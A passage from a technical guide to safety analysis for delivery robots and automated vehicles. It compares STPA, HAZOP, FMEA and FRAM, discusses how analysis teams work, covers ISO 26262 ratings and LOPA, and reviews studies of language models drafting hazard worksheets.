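Stopping for the passenger would count as correct in the robot's table of options. The unsafe command comes from the building management system, which has its own process model and no feedback on whether the robot has cleared the doorway. A team using STPA examines that system's commands as well as the robot's, so the team would ask when closing the doors could be dangerous. This leads to the constraint that the building management system must not close the doors while a robot is between them. The system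 could meet this constraint if the robot reported when it was fully inside.

Leveson and Thomas would keep the unsafe command on the list even though lift doors reopen when they detect an obstruction, because a safeguard may not work in the worst case. For example, a low robot could pass beneath the sensor's beam.

The control structure also shows where two controllers can command the same thing, such as the robot's speed near a blind corner. The team should specify which command takes priority and what the robot does if it loses communication with the building.

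A team using a table can still consider the building, as Osborne and colleagues did when they wrote three requirements for the building management system. But their table covers only one robot's choices, so the team has to remember to look beyond it.

### What the table makes plainer

An STPA team might record that stopping is unsafe for a robot when somebody is close behind it, and that not stopping is unsafe when somebody is close in front. Each entry is correct, but the team may not notice that both can apply at once. The table of options puts the alternatives side by side, so the column for that situation would contain no safe option. The robot would need to avoid the situation, perhaps by travelling more slowly when somebody is following.

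The table also includes lucky outcomes, such as when a robot takes a detour and avoids an object it has not detected. An STPA team has no reason to look for the false belief that caused the detour, because the detour is not an unsafe control action.

STPA needs a separate description of the system's surroundings. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control structure does not usually show physical or geometric relationships, such as how close two components are, so a blind corner will not usually appear in the diagram. The team can take such features from the operational domain model and use them as contexts for the commands.

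### Three methods on one lane-centring system

In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (2018), Becker, Yount and colleagues, working for the US road safety regulator, applied HAZOP, STPA and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to a system that steers a car along a path within its lane. In FMEA, engineers list how each part or function could fail and what would follow.

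| Method | What the analysts examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | 24 functions, with seven guide words | 153 malfunctions, of which 113 could lead to a hazard |
| FMEA | 13 components and connected systems | 53 failure modes and 211 potential faults |
| STPA | Six control actions | 48 unsafe control actions and 1,005 causal factors |

HAZOP and STPA produced nearly the same hazards for the vehicle as a whole, five from HAZOP and six from STPA. The additional STPA hazard was that neither the driver nor the car is steering. The analysts placed this under a hazard that was on both lists, an improper handover between the driver and the system.

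To find the 48 unsafe control actions, the analysts made tables similar to those in Decision Safety Analysis. For a steering command, one variable was whether the movement would take the car towards or away from its intended path. Another was whether other vehicle systems were requesting movement in the same direction, the opposite direction, both or neither. The analysts combined these values with prompts such as "not provided" and "too much". Many of the results overlapped, so they used an algorithm from logic to merge them. The tables did not include beliefs, which the analysts considered only when they looked for causes.

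### Whether more findings are better

A causal factor is a much smaller unit than a malfunction or a hazard, so the 1,005 causal factors do not show that STPA found nine times as many dangers as HAZOP. The analysts applied 26 prompts for causes to the components and the connections between them, so a system with more connections would have produced more causal factors even if its decisions were no more dangerous. Hawkins uses the number to illustrate how complex the approach is.

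About 60 per cent of the factors were external disturbances (312) or hazardous interactions with other parts of the vehicle (289). For example, electromagnetic interference from another component could corrupt the speed signal. Another 27 concerned an incomplete or incorrect process model or calibration, and 29 concerned software errors. These last two groups make up less than 6 per cent of the total, although many of the sensor faults could also make the controller's process model incorrect. The counts do not show how often bad decisions cause accidents, because the study concentrated on electrical and electronic failures and counted each way a connection could fail as a separate factor.

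A few entries are much more useful to a designer than the rest. The FMEA lists a fault in the algorithm's calculation as one possible cause of insufficient steering. In one STPA entry, the controller makes such an error by miscalculating how much another system is already turning the car, which might happen when the stability control brakes the wheels on one side. Every part could be working when this happens, and designers would know from the entry which calculation to correct.

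The analysts derived 73 safety requirements from the combined STPA and FMEA results, about one for every 14 causal factors. Many findings therefore led to the same remedy. Similarly, the York group's 834 lines of HAZOP added no requirements for the delivery robots. Repetition can still be useful, since a test engineer may want to simulate several of the faults behind one requirement. But a list of a thousand entries takes time to review, and important ones are easier to overlook.

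A better comparison would count the requirements that only one method produced and the hours each method took. Becker and colleagues had a different aim. They used HAZOP to identify the vehicle's hazards but not to derive the requirements directly, and they used FMEA to look for causes. Their results support combining the methods more than ranking them.

### Other comparisons

Leveson and Thomas make a much stronger claim for STPA in their handbook. They write that in all of the many evaluations against older methods, STPA found every causal scenario the others found and many more, at a much lower cost. In some cases, the analysts did not know that an accident had already happened, and only STPA identified its cause. These cases are persuasive because the accident is an independent check on the analysis. But the handbook gives no figures for the evaluations and refers readers to presentations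 at STPA workshops for some of them. Leveson and Thomas also developed STPA, so they have an interest in its success.

Independent evidence on the effort STPA requires is less favourable. *Hazard Analysis Using STPA* (Sulaman, 2014) applied the method to a collision avoidance system and concluded that it required moderate effort.

*Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun and Li, 2021) considers four methods for automatic emergency braking, which detects objects on the road, warns the driver and brakes if necessary. One of them, the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), starts from how work normally succeeds. Analysts model the functions needed for everyday performance and ask how ordinary variations in them could combine (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers*, 2025). For instance, a driver might react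 slightly late to a warning that was also slightly late.

Sun and Li judged the methods with the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology, a framework for explaining why people adopt a tool, and discussed combining the methods. Their approach helps teams choose a method that engineers will accept, which matters because a team may abandon a thorough method if it is too difficult to use. However, their approach does not measure how many hazards a team would miss.

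The dressing robot study reports 105 hazards from SHARD and 41 from STPA, but the counts cannot be used to judge which method is better because the methods were applied to different questions. The robot helps people put on garments such as jackets or surgical gowns. One researcher used SHARD, with a flow chart of the software, to look for the robot's errors and then used STPA to look for the user's. The article describes its STPA as a list of possible user errors for each part of the task and does not describe a control structure, so it may not be a full test of the method.

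A different researcher then looked for weaknesses in the results. Even together, the analyses did not adequately cover pets, relatives and other bystanders, the timing of actions shared by robot and user, or long-term effects. For example, helping too often could make a user dependent on the robot. The researchers suggested adding the guide word "periodically" and asking healthcare experts to assess the effects of repeated actions. The gap arose partly because the analysts knew too little about the users, so another engineering method would probably not have filled it.

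In *Case Study Analysis of STPA on an Industrial Cooperative Robot*, Pissoort, Vanoost and colleagues (2023) applied STPA to a robot that works alongside people and to an autonomous mobile robot. They did not compare it with another method, but their experience is relevant to how much effort STPA takes. They noted differences between applying STPA to a new system and to an existing one, and stressed the importance of using the right vocabulary. They also listed losses and hazards for autonomous mobile systems, which could save a delivery robot team some work at the start.

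### Choosing between the methods

| Method | When a team can start | What it suits | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Safety Analysis | When it knows the tasks, surroundings and options | One system choosing among a few options | Low for one or two facts, but rises steeply with each one added |
| HAZOP or SHARD | When it can list functions, steps or messages | Deviations at particular points in a design | Grows in proportion to the number of elements |
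| STPA | When it has one controller, one command and something to control | Several controllers, including people, that affect one another | Manageable for unsafe control actions; the causes take expertise and can run to a thousand lines |
| FMEA | When it has a list of parts or functions | Equipment that can break | Grows with the number of parts |
| FRAM | When people can describe how the work normally goes | Work in which people constantly adapt | The studies above give no figures |

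Leveson and Thomas see STPA's early start as an advantage over older methods, which they say need a fairly detailed design. But Becker and colleagues used HAZOP and a functional form of FMEA at the concept stage, so the difference is smaller than Leveson and Thomas suggest. STPA does have an advantage when a design so far consists only of a few responsibilities, because the team can use the analysis to decide what feedback each controller needs.

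The number of controllers is a better guide to the choice. In a literature review cited by Neurohr and colleagues, STPA was the only method researchers had applied to automated ships with explicit attention to communication with the shore control centre. A robot that depends on Robot HQ and a building management system presents a similar problem on a smaller scale.

Teams can also combine methods. Stefanakos and colleagues used SHARD and STPA together on their mammography robot. For the York robots, a team could first draw the control structure and check every command between the robot and the building for the four types of error. It could then make a table of options for difficult choices such as the blind corner, apply guide words to the steps that lead to those choices, and use FMEA for the brakes and sensors.

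For one robot on a single floor with no doors to open, the table and a targeted HAZOP would probably be enough. When the robot starts to use the lift, the team should add STPA, at least for the commands that move the robot, the doors and the lift.

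## Who takes part in the analysis and how the sessions run

Every method described so far depends on what the people using it know. A team that applies the guide word "late" to the lift doors needs somebody who knows how long the doors stay open. A cleaner may know that staff prop a fire door open every afternoon, which no drawing of the building shows. One engineer is unlikely to know all of this, so a team has to do the analysis.

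### What each person contributes

| Person | What they can supply | Where they matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Study leader | The plan, the guide words and the pace of discussion | Preparation and every session |
| Recorder | A record that somebody who was absent could follow | Every session |
| Safety engineer | Knowledge of the methods, past accidents and the safety case | Every step |
| Perception designer | What the sensors miss and how old their data may be | Comparing belief with reality |
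| Planning designer | Every command the system can give, and the rules for choosing one | Listing options and finding causes |
| Operator or maintainer | How people really load, clean, move and restart the machine | Describing the environment and finding causes |
| Human-factors specialist | How people read signals and what they do when hurried or startled | Unsafe actions by people |
| Legal specialist | Duties on privacy, accessibility and accountability | Setting the operating context and judging remedies |
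| People exposed to the risk | How they move through the place, and what would hurt or frighten them | Describing the environment and judging outcomes |

The two designers should attend together. If the robot treats a missing camera reading as empty space, as in the STPA example, each designer may think their own part is correct, and they find the fault only when they explain the parts to each other.

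According to The Petro Solutions' *Defining Roles and Responsibilities of the HAZOP Team*, the leader should be as independent of the design team as possible. A designer who led the study would have to ask colleagues to criticize the designer's own work. The leader also agrees with management on who joins the team and makes sure the record is complete.

Practitioners disagree about how much the leader needs to know about the system. Some say the leader only has to keep the meeting moving, but Lihoutech's *Hazard & Operability Studies* likens such a leader to someone guiding an expedition without a map. The UK Ministry of Defence also considers it vital that the leader understands the process in some detail, because a leader who doesn't may slow down a team that does. For the delivery robot, a safety engineer from another project could be independent and, after a few days with the design documents,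 well informed.

A small core team can do most of the analysis and call in others when the discussion reaches their subject. People exposed to the risk can take part without learning the guide words. For example, a wheelchair user or a visitor with a guide dog can describe an ordinary trip through the building, and the safety engineer can translate the difficulties into deviations.

### Preparing the sessions

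IEC 61882, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), is the international standard for HAZOP. It covers the definition of a study, its preparation, the sessions, and the documentation and follow-up. Under the current edition, a dedicated team carries out the study. Primatech (2017), a process-safety company, takes "dedicated" to mean that other duties must not distract members from the study.

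Before the first session, the leader of a study of the delivery robot would collect the domain model, the activity diagrams, the list of options and the known limits of the sensors. The team should receive these in advance, along with the agreed meaning of each guide word, so that it doesn't spend the first morning learning how the robot works.

The leader also has to estimate how long the sessions will take. Feltoe (2013) recommends basing the estimate on the number of parts to be examined, with an allowance for breaks, but reports that managers often just tell the leader how much time is available. If each line of the worksheet takes five minutes on average, the York group's full HAZOP of the delivery robots, with 834 lines, would take about 70 hours. At five hours a day and three days a week, that is nearly five weeks. A team with only one week should openly reduce the scope, for example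 by using the targeted HAZOP, instead of rushing through every line.

A shortage of time also changes what a team finds. *A group-based hands-on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis* reports that radiotherapy staff who were learning FMEA had little time for discussion and mainly listed common failures from routine practice. Lack of time keeps other analyses from starting. In the hospital study *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff proposed 19 analyses over six months, completed eight, and dropped seven because the participants had no time.

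### From the opening question to the recorded action

Suppose the team is examining the robot's decision about whether to enter the lift. The leader asks the planning designer what should happen. The designer answers that the robot should go in when the doors are fully open and there is room, and the recorder writes this down as the intention. The leader then gives the guide word "early" and asks how the robot could enter too soon.

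The planning designer explains that the robot sets off once its scanner has shown a clear path for one second. The perception designer adds that the scanner cannot detect anybody standing beside the doorway. A wheelchair user who works on the second floor says that when the lift is crowded she has no room to turn, so she comes out backwards and cannot see what is behind her. The designers had assumed anybody leaving would see the robot and walk round it.

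The recorder can now complete the line. The deviation is that the robot enters before a passenger has left. The cause is a check that covers only part of the lift, and the consequence is a collision with somebody who cannot see the robot. The existing safeguard is a bumper, which stops the robot only after contact. The leader asks the planning designer to propose, by a set date, where the robot should wait and how it can tell that everyone who wants to get out has left. The team does not design the remedy during the session. The recorder reads the line back, and the leader moves on to "late".

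A discussion like this might take ten minutes, while a guide word that adds nothing takes one minute. If the team is still arguing after 15 minutes, it probably lacks a fact, such as the width of the scanner's field of view. The leader can then record the question as an action and move on.

Someone still has to follow up the actions after the last session. Feltoe makes senior managers responsible for confirming that each action is complete or that the company has formally accepted an exception.

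### A mixed team and a robot that holds patients

Stefanakos and colleagues describe a mixed team working on MammoBot, a two-armed robot that supports patients with reduced upper-body strength during breast X-rays. Radiographers cannot hold these patients up because of the radiation. The robot has to keep a person in an uncomfortable position, so it cannot use the usual safeguards of keeping away from people or stopping on contact. Patients also have little chance to get used to the robot, because they come for screening only about once every three years.

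The researchers began with the procedure. In workshops, a radiographer set out the usual order of steps and the points where staff make decisions. Roboticists explained which tasks the arms could perform and where a person should still confirm the next move. The team also met representatives of the Spinal Injuries Association, a British charity, who described the physical and psychological difficulties patients may have with positioning.

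The resulting activity diagram runs from starting the robot to releasing the patient and marks each stage as automated, manual or mixed. Everybody could therefore discuss the same step, whether they thought of it as a trajectory, a clinical view or a source of shoulder pain.

The team used the diagram for two analyses. In the first, radiographers, roboticists, computer scientists and legal experts applied SHARD's five guide words to the actions and decisions. The worksheet lists 77 deviations at 18 points in the diagram. The legal experts advised on patient data, safety standards and accountability. To protect privacy, MammoBot had already been designed to track patients with thermal sensors instead of ordinary cameras.

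The second analysis applied STPA only to the people. It identified 35 unsafe actions, each attributed to the radiographer or the patient, and seven errors that could occur at any stage, such as trusting the automation too much. Separating the two roles was useful because their errors need different remedies. A clearer display could help prevent a radiographer from approving a movement without checking the safety margins. A patient who is in pain and unable to say so would need a way to stop the robot with very little effort.

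Many of the hazards involve people and equipment that are working normally but act at the wrong time relative to each other. For example, the radiographer might accept the patient's posture before the patient has settled, so the robot plans its movement from a position she no longer holds. The patient might also think the procedure is over and move while the robot's arms are still returning to rest. In the SHARD worksheet, the team rated 7 of the 12 "early" deviations as high hazards, but only 2 of the 14 "late" ones. Most delays would only keep the patient waiting. The two serious ones were a fault that the robot detects too late and a request to stop that takes too long to reach the motors.

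Before the analyses, the system had 19 requirements. The team tightened all of them and added eight.

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Radiographer's commands | Respond in less than one second | Respond only when the safety conditions hold; the one-second limit applies from then on |
| X-ray | Keep the patient in the required posture | Allow exposure only when the posture is stable, the arms are still and the patient is ready |
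| Patient's wellbeing | Detect fatigue or discomfort | Also check before each exposure and each major change of position |
| Settling time | No requirement | Wait for a minimum period after any change of posture or interruption |
| Uncertain readings | No requirement | Show when an automated judgement is provisional |

Stefanakos and colleagues trace 13 of the 27 final requirements to SHARD alone, seven to STPA alone and seven to both. One of the additions needs more work. It requires the robot to go into a posture with low force and low rigidity after a fault or an interruption, before anybody intervenes. But the worksheet also rates withdrawing support while the patient still depends on it as a high hazard, so going limp could be the more dangerous response for somebody who cannot hold herself up.

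### What the mixed team can take credit for

Stefanakos and colleagues say their meetings with the charity shaped the preparation steps, the comfort checks and the points at which patients can report discomfort. These contributions affected the rest of the analysis because the team applied its guide words to the steps in the diagram. Without a comfort check in the diagram, nobody would have asked what happens when staff skip it.

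The individual hazards are harder to attribute, since the worksheets do not record who raised them. A team of engineers might also have found most of the premature movements without a radiographer, but the study had no comparison group to show how many they would have missed. The researchers believe that either method alone would probably have missed some hazards. However, they applied each method to a different question, as in the dressing robot study.

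The charity helped to shape the procedure, but the paper does not list it among those who carried out the SHARD analysis. This may have affected the ratings. If staff decide too late that an X-ray needs repeating, the patient has to come back another day. The team rated this as an "annoyance", but a patient who needs help to travel might consider it more serious. Stefanakos and colleagues recognise that a single category for non-physical harm is too crude and propose developing it with patients and clinicians.

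They also worked from a model of the procedure, not a robot in clinical use. Their results show how a team can derive a requirement from a hazard, but not whether the new requirements would prevent injuries.

### How much teams differ

Two competent teams can analyse the same process and produce very different lists. In 2009, two teams in the same English hospital trust each carried out an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. They divided the process into much the same steps and each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. Together the teams found 83 failures, and each missed 33 of them.

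In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) then compared the lists with three years of incident reports. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types that the teams had identified. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, which the hospitals reported more often than any other failure. Neither team had listed them, so adding a second team would not have helped. Incident databases record only a small share of errors, but they still revealed this gap. A new delivery robot has no incident history, so its team could look at the lift's fault log and at accidents with trolleys and cleaning machines.

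Teams also differ when they are given the hazards. In *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017) asked 12 people with experience of car safety assessments to rate two hazards of a slow driverless pod: driving into a pedestrian or cyclist, and braking for no reason. The participants worked in three groups and used the car industry's five-level scale, which runs from ordinary quality management to level D, the strictest.

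In the first 25-minute round, the groups gave three different ratings for each hazard. The researchers then moved people between groups and repeated the exercise. Two groups now put the collision at level C, while the third put it at the lowest level, three steps below.

For the last two rounds, the researchers supplied rules that converted speeds and distances into ratings. In the first of these, the groups again gave three different answers for each hazard. In the final round they agreed on level A for the braking, but their ratings of the collision still varied by up to two levels. The agreement on braking was partly accidental, because one group considered the harm more severe than the others did. Khastgir and colleagues conclude that the rules reduced variation, but these results only weakly support that conclusion.

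The groups' comments are more informative than their ratings because they show that the groups made different assumptions about the pod and its surroundings. The groups also filled gaps in the rules with their own assumptions, such as whether a collision was head-on or from the side. A team can deal with this by writing its assumptions at the top of the worksheet before it rates anything. The experts also had little time and limited information, so ratings might vary less within a project team that has the full design.

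### Dominance, fatigue and missing knowledge

A confident senior member can settle a question before others have thought about it. One remedy is to have people write down their answers separately before they talk. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* describes how staff at a British radiotherapy centre did this when scoring 34 possible failures in lung treatment. For half of them, individual scores for severity, likelihood or ease of detection differed by more than five points on a ten-point scale. If the staff had scored aloud, much of that disagreement might have stayed hidden. The meeting was still useful, since the team removed two failures from the list and added four.

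The team should keep the original scores as well as the agreed ones. In *A technology-specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, two physicists scored independently and the team discussed the differences until it agreed, but nobody formally recorded those differences, so a later reader cannot tell which scores were disputed. Working independently before discussion also works for finding hazards. The leader can give everybody two minutes to write down causes before anybody speaks, and then start with the most junior person.

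Fatigue is a risk because the work is technically detailed and requires long periods of concentration. The Government of Western Australia's *Human factors in the HAZOP process* recommends frequent breaks, sending out information in advance, and spreading meetings over several days instead of running beyond normal working hours. A team that always follows the robot's journey from start to finish will reach the unloading step when it is most tired, so the leader could schedule the analysis of the most dangerous decisions for the mornings.

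Missing expertise is harder to notice, because nobody in the room knows what the absent person would have said. For the antibiotic study, the researchers invited 70 healthcare professionals, and 14 took part. They later sent the results to the other 56, but only three replied with comments. One of them, a consultant, pointed out that the teams had overlooked allergy checks and the recording of patients' age and weight. These were important gaps, but emailing a worksheet is a poor way to recruit people who can find them. A short conversation about one step, arranged when the project sets its timetable, requires much less effort from them. The recorder should also note which kinds of expertise were absent from each session, so that the team can return to the affected lines.

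### Language models as assistants

A language model can draft a worksheet in minutes, and researchers have begun to measure how good the drafts are. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 cases from real car projects and tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 of them. In every case, a car produces drive force when it should not, but the road, weather, speeds and other traffic vary. The models had to describe what would happen and who would be at risk, and rate the risk. Another language model scored the descriptions from 0 to 1 by how well they matched the engineers' own. The researchers checked a sample of these scores against experts' ratings and found close agreement.

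The models were good at identifying who could be hurt but poor at explaining how. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, scored 0.97 for the people at risk, 0.63 for the physical consequence and 0.20 for the chain of events. No model scored higher on the chain of events, which shows designers where to intervene. Wu and colleagues still describe many of the narratives as plausible, which is a reason for caution because a tired team may accept a fluent description without checking it.

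A common error was to leave out details of the situation. In one case, the engineers described a car on a downhill road hitting a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model described a straight road and left out the distance. The published scenario gives the distance but does not mention a slope, so the slope may not have been in the model's input. The scores also measure agreement with a single reference answer, so a model could lose marks for a different but valid description. No engineers took the same test, and the pod experiment suggests that they would not all have matched the reference either.

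The risk ratings were worse, with the most accurate combination of model and prompt choosing the correct safety level in 53 per cent of cases. A few simple rules written by the researchers did better than 13 of the 18 combinations at rating whether people could still avoid the harm. The share of safety-relevant hazards that the models misclassified as needing only ordinary quality management, a dangerous error, rose from 15 to 41 per cent when they were asked to write out their reasoning first.

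Two other projects use models in a more limited way. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents free software in which a model completes parts of an STPA. The paper reports high accuracy and time savings when the software was tried on real analyses by engineers and researchers. However, a model that reproduces an existing analysis well may also reproduce its gaps.

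*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a generator that bases its scenarios on incident reports from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, so that an analyst can check the evidence behind each one. The researchers judged realism by comparing each scenario with the most similar report in a held-out set. This method penalises invention but would also give a low score to a real hazard that nobody has yet reported. They intend the scenarios as suggestions for experts to review, not as predictions of how likely an event is.

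On this evidence, a team could ask a model who else might be in the corridor or what the worksheet has left out, and leave the causes and ratings to people. The team should finish its own list first, for the same reason that members should write down their scores before they talk. The recorder can mark the model's entries so that somebody checks each one against the actual design. Newer models may do better than the nine tested, and a team can find out by trying its chosen model on an old project whose hazards the team already knows.

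### Keeping the reviewer separate

The reviewer of the analysis should not have taken part in the sessions. Anybody who helped to write the list has already accepted its assumptions, such as that passengers leaving a lift will see the robot. Hawkins and colleagues address reviewers and safety assessors as a group separate from engineers and developers. The study leader cannot be the reviewer, even if independent of the designers, because the leader chose the guide words and helped to choose the team.

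For a more thorough analysis, a second team can repeat the work and look for bias in the first team's assumptions. Khastgir and colleagues consider this impractical for the car industry, which lacks the time and people. A smaller project could have a second team repeat the analysis for only the most dangerous decisions, such as entering the lift and approaching a blind corner.

The team should give the reviewer the finished list of hazards along with the diagrams, its assumptions, the guide words it skipped, the scores on which members disagreed and the names of those who attended each session. If the reviewer finds a gap, the team should hold another session to deal with it. A reviewer who fills the gap has helped write the analysis, so someone else then has to review that part.

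## Ranking the hazards and writing safety requirements

A finished analysis may contain dozens of hazardous scenarios, and the designers cannot give them all the same attention. They have to judge how serious each one is, decide how much protection it needs, and specify that protection in testable requirements.

### Severity and the surroundings

Severity is how badly a scenario could hurt someone, and it depends on the surroundings as well as the machine. The same impact is worse for a small child than for an adult. Hawkins and colleagues expect minor injuries at most if a driverless car enters a roundabout and hits another car, but possibly a death if it hits a cyclist. On an icy road, the other car could also slide into a fixed object, making the crash worse for the people inside. An insulin pump that wrongly reduces a dose could kill a patient who has other health problems, or one whose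 clinician does not notice the change.

A wet floor can turn a near miss into a collision. The delivery robot, moving at 0.62 metres per second on a dry floor, can just stop before hitting a box half a metre away. If water halves its braking force, it hits the box at about 0.44 metres per second.

A team should therefore rate each scenario for the worst surroundings that the operational domain model allows, and record its assumptions. If the worst case needs very different protection from the other cases, the team can split the scenario. For example, a single rating for "person in the path" would either overstate the danger to adults or understate the danger to children.

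### Severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems, combines severity with two other ratings. Exposure is how often a vehicle is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm. Controllability is how easily the people involved, usually the driver, could avoid that harm.

| Rating | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S0: no injuries | S3: life-threatening or fatal injuries |
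| Exposure | E0: almost never | E4: very often |
| Controllability | C0: generally controllable | C3: difficult or impossible to control |

As *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) explains, engineers add the three ranks and convert the total into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which sets how rigorous the development must be. A total of 10 gives level D, the strictest; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower, or a zero on any scale, needs only ordinary quality management (QM). For example, a life-threatening hazard in an everyday situation gets level D if drivers can hardly control it (3 + 4 + 3), but level B if almost all drivers can control it (3 + 4 + 1).

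A driverless vehicle has nobody to provide that control. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) concludes that controllability will generally rise to C3 once a car drives itself without constant supervision, because the person inside may be blind or never have learned to drive. If every hazard is rated C3, the controllability scale no longer helps separate them.

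People outside the vehicle may still be able to avoid the harm. In *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017) rated an unmanned vehicle that follows roadworks along the hard shoulder of German motorways. They based controllability on the surrounding traffic. Because the vehicle travels at no more than 12 kilometres per hour, they judged that people in its path could generally avoid it, so the requirement to detect obstacles needed only ordinary quality management.

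The requirement to stay out of the motorway lane was initially at level D. The team then added a separate limit on the steering angle. A vehicle that can steer only slightly enters the lane slowly, which gives other drivers more time to react. The original requirement therefore fell to level B, and the new limit was assigned level D. This was a good exchange because a fixed limit on an angle is much easier to build and check than software that recognises lane markings.

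Bystanders cannot always react to a robot in time. A wheelchair user backing out of a lift, for example, cannot see a robot behind her, however slowly it moves. A team that counts on bystanders' reactions when ranking a hazard should specify which people it has in mind.

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the driver's reactions with two kinds of evidence. "Transferability" is the vehicle's ability to switch to a fallback and reach a safe state in time. "Predictability" is how well other people can anticipate what the vehicle will do. Each has four classes, from 0 (best) to 3 (worst). The combined class is the transferability class, raised by one if predictability is class 2 or by two if it is class 3, and capped at 3. A robot with a reliable fallback (class 1) whose sudden pauses confuse passers-by (class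 2) would be in class 2 overall.

Shinde and colleagues present this formula only as an illustration, and data on real hazardous events would have to support it before a standard could adopt it. Two of their rules are useful without the formula. Engineers should compare the fallback they designed with the one the vehicle can achieve in a given place, since a car cannot pull onto a blocked shoulder. They should also not count a fallback twice, once to lower the rating and again as the measure that satisfies it.

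### Ratings for an automated depot

*Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* applies the road-vehicle scheme to delivery vans that drive themselves between washing, charging and loading bays. Sensors around the depot track everything that moves, and a central computer sends each van its path. The paper identifies eight hazards, such as a loss of braking or a delayed message, each of which could end in a collision with a pedestrian, and derives six safety goals from them. In the table, "slow" means below 10 miles per hour and "fast" means 10 to 25.

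| Safety goal | Slow, pedestrians restricted | Fast, pedestrians restricted | Fast, pedestrians unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The van detects obstacles by itself | QM | QM | B |
| The brakes can stop the van fully | QM | QM | B |
| The van keeps to limits on speed and acceleration | A | A | C |
| The wireless link is reliable and monitored | QM | QM | A |
| The depot's sensors detect obstacles | QM | A | C |
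| An emergency stop is always available | QM | A | C |

The study recommends starting with slow vans in areas where the depot restricts pedestrians, which is sensible because no goal then needs more than level A. But it gives no ratings for slow vans among unrestricted pedestrians, the case that most resembles a delivery robot in a corridor.

The two B ratings are also doubtful. According to the study, obstacle detection and braking need only level B because the van's automatic emergency braking provides some controllability. But emergency braking depends on the same detection and brakes, so if either fails, it can't reduce the danger.

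Another requirement contains an arithmetic error. The van must stop if it loses contact with the depot for more than three seconds. The researchers chose this limit because the van can sense obstacles 10 metres ahead and, by their calculation, covers that distance in three seconds at 15 miles per hour. It actually takes about a second and a half. Reviewers can find this mistake because the study gives the speed and sensing range behind the limit, which is a good reason to record such assumptions next to every number in a requirement.

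### Whether the safeguards are enough

An integrity level specifies how carefully designers should build a function, but not whether all the safeguards together reduce the risk enough. Analysts can check this roughly with layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a method from the chemical industry. They estimate how often a dangerous event begins, then multiply that frequency by each safeguard's probability of failing when needed.

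In the 2025 presentation that proposed new guide words for AI, Chambers also applied LOPA to the driverless factory vehicle. The dangerous event is a navigation error that occurs because conditions in the factory have changed since the vehicle's training. Its assumed frequency is 0.1 a year, or once in ten years. The vehicle has four safeguards:

| Safeguard | Probability of failure when needed |
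|---|---|
| Anomaly detector that puts the vehicle into a safe state | 0.1 |
| Operator who can override the vehicle remotely | 0.1 |
| Separate laser-based collision avoidance | 0.01 |
| Hard-wired emergency stop button | 0.1 |

Multiplying everything gives the expected number of collisions a year:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001

That is one in a million, ten times better than the target of one in 100,000. But the multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Chambers notes on the same worksheet that the anomaly detector may share failures with the main system if both learned from similar data. Suppose that it has exactly the same blind spots. Whenever the main system makes this error, the detector misses it too, so its probability of failure is 1:

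0.1 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00001

The result now equals the target and leaves no margin. The remote override and the stop button also have something in common, because both need an operator to notice the danger and act. The worksheet treats the button as independent since its wiring does not rely on the AI software, but the wiring does not help if nobody presses the button. If the two safeguards always fail together, they count as one:

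0.1 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001

The estimate is now one in 10,000 a year, ten times the target and a hundred times the original figure. The increase comes entirely from new assumptions about what fails together, since the equipment is unchanged.

Even the corrected figures are only a rough check. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) write in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* that LOPA cannot be used if the safeguards are not independent. The analyst then needs a fault tree or an event tree, diagrams that can show a shared cause explicitly. Bridges and Dowell helped create LOPA. One of its basic rules is that an analyst may not count the same work group twice in one scenario.

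A safeguard also includes everything it needs to work. Bridges and colleagues report that pressure relief valves at several companies' sites failed between 0.1 and 2 per cent of the time. But in about 1 to 4 per cent of cases, staff had left the valves on either side closed, which made the relief valves useless. For the factory vehicle's stop button, the analyst would have to include the chance that nobody is within reach of it.

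Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, applies the same principle to people. An operator counts as a safeguard only if they can detect the problem, decide what to do and carry it out. The UK's Health and Safety Executive does not accept an operator as a safeguard if they depend on the ordinary control system's sensor and alarm, or have other demands on their time. A remote operator who sees only the factory vehicle's own camera feed would probably not qualify.

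The starting frequency is also uncertain. Bridges and colleagues warn that even 20 years of records from one site may be too few to justify a low failure rate, and a new robot has none. Drift also persists, so one occurrence could require the safeguards to work many times. A vehicle whose performance has drifted could misjudge obstacles every day until somebody notices.

The target comes from outside the calculation, and people may disagree about it. Hawkins and colleagues describe a UK Law Commission consultation in which none of the three standards offered for driverless cars won a majority: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause accidents, or safer than the average driver.

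### Why risk priority numbers mislead

Many teams rank failures by a risk priority number. They score severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiply the three scores. Chambers did this for the factory vehicle:

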